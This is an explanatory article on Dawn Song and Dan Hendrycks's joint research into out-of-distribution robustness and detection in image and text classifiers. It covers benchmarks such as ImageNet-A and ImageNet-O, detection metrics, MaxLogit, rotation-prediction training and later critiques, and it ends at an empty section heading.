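# Dawn Song's work with Dan Hendrycks on out-of-distribution robustness and uncertainty

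## The collaboration and the two problems it studied

Dawn Song and Dan Hendrycks are computer scientists who wrote a series of papers together at the University of California, Berkeley, between 2019 and 2022. The papers concern how machine-learning models behave on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a different source, or from different conditions, than the training data. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. Most of the models are classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes, such as kinds of animal, or positive and negative reviews.

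An ordinary classifier always picks a label from its list, even when none fits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned that classifiers therefore often fail silently, assigning a high probability to a badly wrong answer. Their example was a medical model that keeps giving high-confidence diagnoses when it should refer the hard cases to a person.

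### The people and the papers

Song came to the subject from computer security. She earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 2002, taught at Carnegie Mellon, joined the Berkeley faculty in 2007 and won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2010. Schmidt Sciences, which made her a senior fellow in 2025, lists AI safety and security first among her research interests on its *Fellows Community* page. Hendrycks earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Chicago in 2018 and a doctorate at Berkeley in 2022. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

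The formal tie between them was the doctorate. Jacob Steinhardt, then an assistant professor at Berkeley, chaired the committee for Hendrycks's dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), and Song co-chaired it. The dissertation's chapter on reliability reproduces seven papers. Song is a co-author of six:

- June 2019: Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), added a rotation-guessing task to a classifier's ordinary training.
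- July 2019: Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), collected unaltered photographs that reliably fool image classifiers.
- April 2020: Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), compared older and newer language models on shifted text.
- June 2020: Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested image classifiers on several shifts, among them artistic renditions, new locations and different cameras.
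- December 2021: Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, in *PixMix*, used fractals to vary the training images.
- 2022: Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, moved detection to larger and more realistic image tasks.

The dates come from Dan Hendrycks's page on dblp, a public computer science bibliography. They mark the first public version, except for the 2022 entry, which is a conference date; six of that paper's eight authors had posted a related preprint, *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation*, in November 2019. Hendrycks is first author on all six papers, and Song is last on four, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher in this field. The papers have between four and thirteen authors, and Xiaoyuan Liu shares equal credit with Hendrycks on the Transformer paper, so the results are the work of teams rather than Song and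 Hendrycks alone. Their later papers together include *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which appeared at a 2025 conference, and *A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025.

Song also co-directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence, but most of this work seems to predate the center. Sandbox Labs AI's *Building Responsible Decentralized AI* (2025) describes the center as active since fall 2021, though a blog post is a weak source for a founding date. Krohn (2022), in *Responsible Decentralized Intelligence*, names Song as co-director in December 2022. Of the six papers, only *PixMix* first appeared between those two dates. The papers on self-supervision, natural images and Transformers list UC Berkeley as both researchers' only affiliation.

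In these titles, self-supervised learning means training on a task whose answers come from the data itself, so nobody needs to label anything. For example, a program rotates a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to output the angle. Pretraining means training on a large general dataset before training on the task of interest. A Transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models.

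Two image collections also appear repeatedly in this work. ImageNet is a large set of labeled photographs. Its standard version covers 1,000 classes, and a bigger version covers about 22,000. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

### Withstanding a shift and noticing one

OOD generalization means answering correctly on inputs that belong to a known class but differ from the training data in other ways. For example, suppose an app learned to identify garden plants, including roses, from photographs taken in sunshine. It should still answer "rose" when a user photographs one in the rain.

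Now the user photographs a mushroom, which isn't on the app's list, so every answer the app could give is wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing that the picture fits none of the app's classes, so that the app can abstain or ask for help.

In his dissertation, Hendrycks describes the two problems as "withstanding change" and "detecting change". He and his colleagues make the same division in the Transformer paper, where they say that a model must generalize whenever it can, but must detect when an input belongs to no known class and fall back on cautious behavior. *Natural Adversarial Examples* has a separate test set for each ability. ImageNet-A contains hard pictures of known classes, and ImageNet-O contains pictures of things outside those classes.

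The two abilities need separate tests because they call for opposite behavior. An app that declined to identify every odd-looking picture would do well on the mushroom and fail on the wet rose. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out in the Transformer paper that more accurate image classifiers are not reliably better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

The boundary between the two problems is less clear in practice than in their definitions, because it depends on how the classes were chosen. CIFAR-10 has a truck class, but it leaves out pickup trucks, which have their own class in the related dataset CIFAR-100. In the self-supervision paper, Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as a source of unfamiliar images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so a pickup counted as something to flag, even though many users would have accepted the answer "truck".

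### Earlier work without Song

On the generalization side, the main predecessor is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It degrades the ImageNet test photographs with fifteen kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths, for a total of 75 corruptions. Models are trained only on clean images and then tested on the damaged ones. The corruptions are everyday ones rather than the worst-case distortions an attacker would compute, and fixing the list in advance stops researchers from picking corruptions that favor their own method. An early result was that relative robustness to corruption had barely changed between AlexNet and the later ResNet family, two landmark designs for image classifiers.

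The detection work starts from the baseline paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which Hendrycks worked on at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021), the baseline paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its method was still not trivial to beat five years later. Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so this assessment is not independent, but the later papers do still compare against the method.

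The paper also made testing easier. Good collections of anomalies were scarce, so Hendrycks and Gimpel used one existing dataset as the familiar data and another as the unfamiliar data.

Outlier Exposure came next, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. It is a way of training a better detector by showing the network a large, varied set of outliers and teaching it to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it sees one. For a familiar image $x$ of class $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the training minimizes the average of

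$$-\log f_y(x) + \lambda\, H(\mathcal{U}; f(x')).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output. The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The second, a cross-entropy, grows as the output on the outlier moves away from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments. The training outliers share no images with the test anomalies, so better detection means that the network has learned something about unfamiliar inputs in general. For instance, a house-number classifier learned to flag emojis after exposure to natural images.

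### Turning confidence into an anomaly score

The baseline needs no new machinery, because a classifier already produces the number it uses. For each class $k$ the network computes a raw score $z_k$. A function called the softmax then converts the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, or the classifier's confidence. Negating it gives an anomaly score that rises as confidence falls, and a higher score suggests a more unusual input.

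The confidence is a poor estimate of the chance that the classifier is right. The exponential exaggerates small differences between raw scores. If three classes have raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, the top class gets a confidence of 84%, and raising its score to 5 increases that to 94%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in its top answer was 91%. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 80% on test images it got wrong.

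The method still works because detection only requires ranking inputs by confidence. If unfamiliar inputs tend to get 80% while familiar ones get 99%, a threshold between the two will separate them, even though 80% is absurdly high for random noise.

A more natural-sounding alternative did worse. It trains a model to estimate how probable each input itself is, then flags the improbable ones. Hendrycks recalls that in 2016 such models detected anomalies at close to chance. The Outlier Exposure paper describes an advanced one that, after training on CIFAR-10, could rate pictures of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10's own images.

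### Measuring detection

Plain accuracy misleads here. If one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. Accuracy also depends on where someone sets the threshold. The papers use three other measures, and a toy case with five inputs is enough to show how each works. Sorted from most to least suspicious, they are:

| Confidence | Anomaly score | What the input is |
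|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | unfamiliar |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | familiar |
| 0.80 | −0.80 | unfamiliar |
| 0.90 | −0.90 | familiar |
| 0.99 | −0.99 | familiar |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. Two unfamiliar and three familiar inputs, for example, make six pairs. If the unfamiliar input has the higher score in five of them, AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

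AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector has caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The first alarm in the table is correct, so precision is 100% when recall reaches 50%. The detector needs three alarms to catch the second unfamiliar input, and two of them are correct, so precision is 67% when recall reaches 100%. Averaging the two precisions gives an AUPR of 83%, which matches the AUROC only by coincidence. The guessing level for AUPR is the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test, here two in five, or 40%.

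The false alarm rate at 95% recall (FPR95 or FAR95 in the papers) is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With only two unfamiliar inputs, the detector must catch both, which puts the threshold at a confidence of 0.80. It then also flags the familiar input at 0.60, which is one of three, so the rate is 33%. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%.

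Unlike AUROC and the false alarm rate, AUPR depends on how rare anomalies are. If each familiar input is replaced with ten copies of itself, AUROC stays at 83% and the false alarm rate at 33%. But the second unfamiliar input now ranks behind ten false alarms, so precision at that point falls to 2 in 12 and AUPR drops to 58%. This difference matters to someone who has to investigate every alarm, and it is why the papers report AUPR next to AUROC.

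It also makes AUPR risky to compare between papers. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 97% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with unfamiliar pictures of scenes, which made up about two thirds of the images, so guessing would have scored 67%. In the Outlier Exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 59.2% for the same baseline method. That test used a wider range of anomalies and had one unfamiliar image for every five familiar ones, a ratio that lowered the guessing level to about 17%.

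The definition of the false alarm rate also varies between papers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), a paper on improving the softmax detector, reverses the definition used in the Song and Hendrycks papers. It measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. For the same detector on the five inputs above, that gives one of two, or 50%, while the Song and Hendrycks papers would report 33%.

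The measures are easier to trust within a single test. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure raised AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% and cut false alarms from 34.9% to 9.5%. The drop in false alarms matters more to anyone running such a system, because about one familiar image in ten still triggers an alarm, down from about one in three. The plain baseline can be nearly useless when the shift is subtle. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text and tried to detect words from weblogs, whose style is fairly close to newswire. AUROC was 61%, and the network's average confidence on the weblog words was 93%.

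## Building test sets from natural images that models get wrong

ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can classify harder pictures. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues built harder tests by adversarial filtration, collecting a large pool of examples and keeping only those that a chosen model gets wrong. Language researchers had already filtered text datasets in a similar way, but they usually removed only the easiest examples. Hendrycks and colleagues were the first to collect an image dataset by this method.

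They call the results natural adversarial examples because the photographs are unaltered. Most earlier research on adversarial examples used images whose pixels an attacker had changed slightly.

### Collecting ImageNet-A

The team first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, aiming for a list on which any mistake would be egregious. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a worse fault than mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They avoided rare classes, classes that often appear as backdrops, such as "valley", and classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee". They then worked through four steps:

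1. They downloaded images of each class from sites including iNaturalist and Flickr, relying on the labels and tags that users had supplied.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ten crops of every image. They deleted the image if any crop got a correct answer, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 images of each type of confusion, because a few, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common.
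4. They picked the final images by hand, looking for clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. Graduate students memorized the class list for this job, which took several months.

The counts for dragonflies show how much each step discarded:

| Stage | Dragonfly images left |
|---|---|
| Download | 81,413 |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| Cap on each confusion | 1,452 |
| Selection by hand | 80 |

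About 11% of the downloaded images passed the filter. Because the shortlist of 1,452 was capped at 15 images per wrong class, the networks must have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 other classes. The last cut was partly due to limited time, and the team could have picked hundreds more. Still, only about one in a thousand downloaded images made the final set, so a score on ImageNet-A does not estimate how often a classifier fails in ordinary use.

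The finished dataset has 7,500 images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could classify about 90% of them correctly. This human baseline is favorable because the students knew the class list well.

### Early results and failure modes

Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, where guessing would score 0.5%, the results up to 2021 were much lower:

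| Model | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |
| Graduate students (estimate) | about 90% |

Adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small, worst-case pixel changes, slightly worsened the results. CutMix, which pastes regions of one training image into another, was the best of the data augmentation methods. The fourth model learned from ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet, which has about ten times as much labeled data. The team also trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, but its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%.

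Changes to the network's design helped more. Res2Net-50, which replaces ResNet-50's building blocks with newer ones, reached 14.59% without extra data. DeiT-base is a vision Transformer, which processes images without the convolutions used in ResNets. Its score doesn't isolate the effect of its design, because its training included Mixup, an image-blending method that by itself raised a ResNet-50's score from 2.17% to 6.6%.

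The two filtering networks fail on these images by construction, so testing whether the images are hard for other models requires networks that played no part in the filtering. DenseNet-121 reached only 2.16% accuracy, and VGG-16, an older design, reached 2.63%, which shows that the dataset does not just capture the quirks of ResNet-50. Examples that fool one model do not always fool others. In language tasks, examples that fool BERT do not reliably fool even the weaker GPT-1, and images with altered pixels often fool only models from the same family as the one attacked.

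After looking at tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring mistakes:

- Classifiers relied on backgrounds. They associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys.
- They relied on color and texture. One network confidently labeled an image "banana", but classified it correctly when the team changed the colors.
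- They stretched concepts too far, for example by treating thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) or a bicycle as a tricycle.

Predictions could also be unstable. Classifiers labeled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames. These are informal observations by people who had seen many failures, and they don't show how much each cause contributes.

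### ImageNet-O and confident mistakes about unfamiliar objects

ImageNet-O applies the same filtering idea to detecting unfamiliar images. Earlier tests for ImageNet models used textures, scenes or computer-generated blobs as unfamiliar images, and a detector could spot some of these from local pixel patterns alone. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted anomalies that differed in content rather than appearance. They took the larger version of ImageNet, removed everything in the standard 1,000 classes, and kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes anyway. For example, a *Tyrannosaurus rex* is unfamiliar to a model whose only similar class is "triceratops". The researchers then selected 2,000 of the remaining images by hand.

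The test mixes these 2,000 unfamiliar images with 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs from 200 familiar classes, so a detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR of 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%. With softmax confidence as the score, ResNet-50 got 16.2%, slightly worse than guessing, and DeiT-base got 24.8%. DeiT-base's accuracy on ImageNet-A was 13 times ResNet-50's, but its detection score was only about 1.5 times as high.

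Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ResNet-50 to 21.86%, but this gain is hard to interpret because the larger dataset contains the images that are supposed to be unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend the test only for models trained on the standard 1,000 classes. Adding rotation prediction left the score at 16.2%.

### MaxLogit

Softmax confidence is a less reliable way to detect anomalies when a classifier has many similar classes. Suppose the classes are Norfolk terrier, Norwich terrier, candle and canoe. A photograph of a Norfolk terrier gets raw scores of 9, 9, 1 and 1. The two terrier classes split the probability, so the confidence is only 50%. An unfamiliar object gets scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1, for a confidence of 87%. Ranking the images by confidence would therefore make the terrier seem more anomalous than the unfamiliar object.

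In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using the largest raw score directly. Raw scores are also called logits, hence the name MaxLogit. Its anomaly score is $-\max_k z_k$, which is −9 for the terrier and −4 for the unfamiliar object, so the order is now correct. The logarithm of the softmax confidence is

$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

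MaxLogit drops the second term, which is the one that penalizes an image for resembling several classes at once.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, replacing softmax confidence with MaxLogit raised average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. On Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, it raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% and reduced false alarms at 95% recall from 52.6% to 36.6%.

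The Places365 average covers five sources of unfamiliar images, and the gain varies widely among them. In the 2019 preprint by Hendrycks and colleagues, AUROC rose from 72% to 98% on generated blobs and from 65% to 79% on textures. On photographs of scene types outside the 365, probably the most realistic of the five sources, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and the false alarm rate rose from 88% to 89%.

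On ImageNet-O, MaxLogit changed AUPR from 16.1% to 15.8% for DenseNet-121 and from 20.5% to 20.6% for a larger network, and it was slightly worse overall across more than ten models. The filter had selected images on which softmax confidence fails, which should have given a rival score some advantage. MaxLogit seems to help mainly with anomalies that look quite different from the training data.

MaxLogit has a clearer advantage when a picture can have several correct labels. Softmax splits probability among the labels, even when a photograph contains both a dog and a bicycle. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of such pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 74.2% for softmax confidence and 90.9% for MaxLogit.

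The same paper introduced Species, a set of over 700,000 iNaturalist photographs meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on ImageNet-21K. Other researchers' models had been pretrained on many of the test categories, which weakened their suggestion that large vision Transformers made detection nearly trivial. On Species, a vision Transformer got an average AUROC of 53.7% with softmax confidence and 61.9% with MaxLogit.

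### Unfamiliar objects in driving scenes

A self-driving car needs to identify which part of a scene is unfamiliar, so labeling a whole image as an anomaly isn't enough. The Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark, from the same paper, requires an anomaly score for every pixel. Its two parts compensate for each other's weaknesses.

StreetHazards uses a driving simulator. Earlier researchers had pasted foreign objects into street photographs, which left telltale signs such as inconsistent lighting. Hendrycks and colleagues instead placed 250 three-dimensional objects in the simulated streets and rendered each scene with them in it, so that the lighting was consistent. Models train on three simulated towns without anomalies, and the test uses two new towns. The anomalies are varied but not always plausible, and include whales, pirate ships and grandfather clocks, sometimes at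 the wrong size.

BDD-Anomaly uses real driving photographs. The team treated motorcycles, bicycles and trains as anomalies and removed every image containing them from the training set. But this provides only three types of unfamiliar object, and none of them is strange on a road.

| Measure | Softmax confidence | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards: false alarms | 33.7% | 26.5% |
| StreetHazards: AUPR | 6.6% | 10.6% |
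| BDD-Anomaly: false alarms | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| BDD-Anomaly: AUPR | 3.7% | 5.4% |

MaxLogit did best of the six methods compared. But to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in StreetHazards, it flagged more than a quarter of the ordinary ones. AUPR is low partly because anomalous pixels are rare, making up an average of 0.83% of the image in BDD-Anomaly.

Many of the false alarms occur along the borders between objects, where the classifier's confidence is split between two labels. MaxLogit produces fewer of these. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that one class's raw score may rise as the other's falls, keeping the maximum high even when confidence drops.

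### Criticisms of ImageNet-A

Filtering with ResNet-50 distorts comparisons between models with very low scores. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A at 0.21%, which is below chance, and the much older AlexNet's at 1.75%. On ordinary ImageNet, ResNet-50 scores 75.75% and AlexNet 56.16%. The newly trained ResNet-50 in the original paper is less affected, but its 2.17% is still only just above AlexNet and below VGG-16, so small differences between such models mean little. The filter is less likely to explain a gap as large as the one between ResNet-50 and DeiT-base.

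Framing also affects accuracy on ImageNet-A. Taesiri and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58% by enlarging each image and cropping to its center. When they tried crops from nine positions at many zoom levels, the center beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A, but only by a little on ordinary ImageNet. They warn that a model could improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the center rather than by getting better at recognizing objects in unusual forms. This is a fair objection to reading every gain as better recognition, but framing doesn't account for most of the difficulty, because the ResNet-50 still gets about 85% of the zoomed images wrong.

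In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) blame large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds for these errors. They tested this by adding an object detector, which finds candidate objects so that the classifier can judge each one separately. With images of the same size, accuracy rose from 7.43% to 22.31% for ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50. For a much stronger classifier, EfficientNet-B7 trained with a method called AdvProp, it rose from 44.70% to 53.95%.

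The detectors had an advantage because they were trained on images with boxes drawn around the objects. Li and colleagues also cropped the ImageNet-A objects by hand, and classifiers still did much worse than skilled human annotators. Backgrounds are therefore a substantial part of the problem but not all of it, consistent with the mix of failures Hendrycks and colleagues described.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

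The most serious criticism of ImageNet-O is that some of its images are wrongly labeled as out-of-distribution. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several detection test sets. Leaving aside unclear cases, they found an object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O sample. Some of the class names overlap in meaning, as with "pickle" and "cucumber". In other cases, an object from an ImageNet class appears elsewhere in the picture.

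Such errors penalize better models. If a strong classifier recognizes a familiar object in the background, the test counts its high confidence as a mistake, while a weaker classifier that misses the object gets credit for its low confidence.

The 20.2% figure applies when all 1,000 classes count as familiar. The original test treats only 200 as familiar, so objects from the other 800 would correctly count as unfamiliar and its error rate could be lower.

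Species has a bigger problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 57.0% of the images they sampled from it, partly because its largest group, fungi, mostly overlaps with ImageNet's "mushroom" class. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses on Species were images that contained an ImageNet object. The near-chance scores on Species are therefore poor evidence that vision Transformers are bad at detection.

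Bitterwolf and colleagues responded with NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that they checked individually. Most of its classes came from Species. MaxLogit clearly improved one vision Transformer's average result on NINCO, but mainly on the easier classes. On the hard classes, it did about as well as softmax confidence, much as it had on ImageNet-O.

### Later scores and current use

Some models now classify most ImageNet-A images correctly. Taesiri and colleagues measured 71.28% accuracy for CLIP ViT-L/14, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the Internet. That score isn't directly comparable with those of models trained only on ImageNet. Li and colleagues had already pointed out that training data from the Internet may come from the same sources as the ImageNet-A images. CLIP also classified 97.16% of the images correctly in at least one of 36 zoom settings, while random guessing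 with 36 tries would get 18%.

Researchers still report ImageNet-A results for new models. *IronViT* (2026) includes it among five tests of classification without task-specific training. In its comparison, SigLIP2 and PE-Core (from *Perception Encoder*, 2025) have the highest averages across the five tests. These averages don't show whether ImageNet-A alone still separates the leading models. If the estimate of 90% human accuracy is about right, CLIP's 2023 score left limited room for improvement.

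Taesiri and colleagues also used adversarial filtration to make a harder test, ImageNet-Hard. They drew on existing datasets and kept images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong at all 324 zoom settings they tried. Leading classifiers that work at the standard 224-by-224-pixel resolution scored below 19%. Because CLIP was the filter this time, the new test probably has its own bias against CLIP and similar models.

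ImageNet-O is also still used, despite the labeling errors. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) used it in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* to test LogitGap, which scores an image by how far its largest raw score exceeds the others. With a smaller CLIP model, AUROC on ImageNet-O was 77.85% for MaxLogit, 79.52% for softmax confidence and 81.32% for LogitGap.

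Liang and colleagues also report AUPR values of about 99%, but these can't be compared directly with DeiT-base's 24.8% because their AUPR measures how well a method detects familiar images, not unfamiliar ones. With all 50,000 ImageNet validation images as the familiar set and only 2,000 unfamiliar images, random guessing would score about 96%.

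## Training models to cope with unfamiliar data

In a 2019 paper on self-supervision and a 2020 paper on Transformers, Hendrycks, Song and their colleagues studied whether training models differently makes them more reliable on unfamiliar data.

### Rotation prediction

An image classifier first converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and then converts the features into class probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues attached a second output to the same features. During training, the second output has to identify each of the image's four rotations (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees). For an image $x$ of class $y$, the training minimizes

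$$-\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{r} \log q(r \mid R_r(x)), \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

The first term is the classifier's usual penalty. In the second term, $R_r(x)$ is the image turned by $r$ degrees, and $q$ is the probability that the second output assigns to the correct angle. Random guessing gives each angle 25% and adds 0.69 to the total, while 90% confidence in the correct angle adds only 0.05. Both outputs share features, so learning to predict angles also changes the features the classifier uses.

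The proposed explanation is that a network must learn about shape to predict how an image has been rotated. Stripes are enough to identify a zebra in a clear photograph, but they don't show whether the zebra is upside down. A network that has also learned about legs and heads may cope better when blur or noise hides the stripes.

Training the network to predict the angle of rotated images raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 72.3% to 76.9%. In a control experiment, the team added rotated images to the training set without training the network to predict the angle, and accuracy fell to 63.7%. This ruled out the possibility that the gain came simply from seeing pictures at more angles.

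### Results on CIFAR-10

| Measure | Without rotation task | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images, after adversarial training | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy under attack, after adversarial training | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Average error with corrupted labels | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images | 91.4% | 96.2% |

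The first two rows use adversarially trained networks because this attack, which can change each color value by up to 8 out of 255, reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Adding the rotation task raised accuracy by 5.6 points under attack and lowered it by 0.7 points on clean images. The gain was smaller, about 1.2 points, when the task was added to TRADES, a stronger defense.

Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 11.6 points under Gaussian noise but fell slightly under JPEG compression. On clean images it rose only from 94.7% to 95.5%, so testing on those alone would have missed most of the improvement.

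For the fourth row, the team replaced between 0% and 100% of the training labels with random ones and averaged the error over eleven levels. They trained the network on the rotation task alone before introducing any labels. Rotation training also improved a method that uses a small set of trusted labels to correct for bad ones. With 5% of the labels trusted, it cut that method's error from 14.6% to 10.5%, while doubling the trusted set instead cut it to 11.6%.

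### Detecting unfamiliar images

For detection, Hendrycks and colleagues kept using the second output after training. They turned each test image to all four angles and added the average angle penalty to a score based on the class probabilities, so an image gets a higher anomaly score when the network can't work out its orientation. When training the network for this experiment, they also gave the rotation task more weight by adding up the four penalties instead of averaging them and halving the result.

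The false alarm rate at 95% recall fell on all eight sources of unfamiliar images, but by very different amounts:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| House numbers | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Average of eight sources | 28.7% | 16.0% |

The gain was only one point on CIFAR-100, the dataset closest to the training data. Other measures improved more; AUROC on CIFAR-100, for example, rose from 87.2% to 90.9%. The method ranked unfamiliar images better overall, but catching the hardest ones still required a low threshold, which caused many false alarms. The lack of any gain on ImageNet-O fits this pattern.

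The paper's claim of large gains on difficult anomalies therefore depends mostly on a different test, one-class detection. A network trains on a single CIFAR-10 class, such as horses, and must then flag images of the other nine. It has no class labels to learn from, so Hendrycks and colleagues trained it to predict how images had been rotated or shifted slightly sideways or vertically. The supervised baseline used Outlier Exposure, which trained a network to separate the one class from a large collection of other images.

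The self-supervised network had an average AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for the baseline, and scored higher on eight of the ten classes. It scored lower on frogs and ten points lower on airplanes. Combining the two methods gave 95.6%, so they seem to supply different information.

On 30 ImageNet classes the difference was much larger, with 85.7% for the self-supervised model against 56.1% for the supervised one. Rotation prediction alone reached 65.3%, which accounts for less than a third of the gap. Most of the rest came from predicting movements and from self-attention, a network component that helps compare distant parts of an image. The paper lists no supervised result with self-attention, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of self-supervision.

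### Later tests of self-supervision

A later test found that rotation prediction can also reduce robustness. In *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022) trained classifiers with several extra tasks and averaged each result over ten runs. In one, a jigsaw task, the network had to identify which of 30 arrangements had been used to shuffle nine patches of a picture.

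| Test set | No extra task | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 86.85% | 89.33% | 90.12% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.22% | 64.40% | 71.02% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs of the same classes) | 76.05% | 78.92% | 80.97% |
| Handwritten digits, corrupted | 77.64% | 69.28% | 71.36% |

Bui and Maifeld-Carucci didn't replicate the experiment exactly. They used eight angles instead of four and a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and their plain classifier was much weaker than the original, which scored 94.7% on clean images. The fall on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is therefore weak evidence against the 2019 result, but it shows that the gain depends on the setup.

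The method has a more basic problem with digits. All four extra tasks reduced accuracy on corrupted digits, and rotation reduced it the most. A likely reason is that orientation gives little information about some digits and is misleading for others. A 0 looks much the same upside down, and a 6 turns into a 9.

Other researchers have used self-supervision to replace labels instead of supplementing them. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) studies contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar features for altered versions of the same picture. After pretraining on clean ImageNet photographs, contrastive networks lost an average of 33% to 37% of their accuracy when the images in a later task were distorted, while supervised networks lost 40% to 41%.

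The order reversed when the distortions were in the pretraining images. On CIFAR-10, contrastive networks lost 20% to 25%, and the supervised one lost 16.7%. Much of the gap seems to arise because the distortions interfere with the random cropping that contrastive learning relies on. Some distortions shuffled patches of the image, and a crop of a shuffled image no longer has a consistent layout. When the researchers cropped first and then shuffled, most of the disadvantage disappeared.

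### Creating distribution shifts in text

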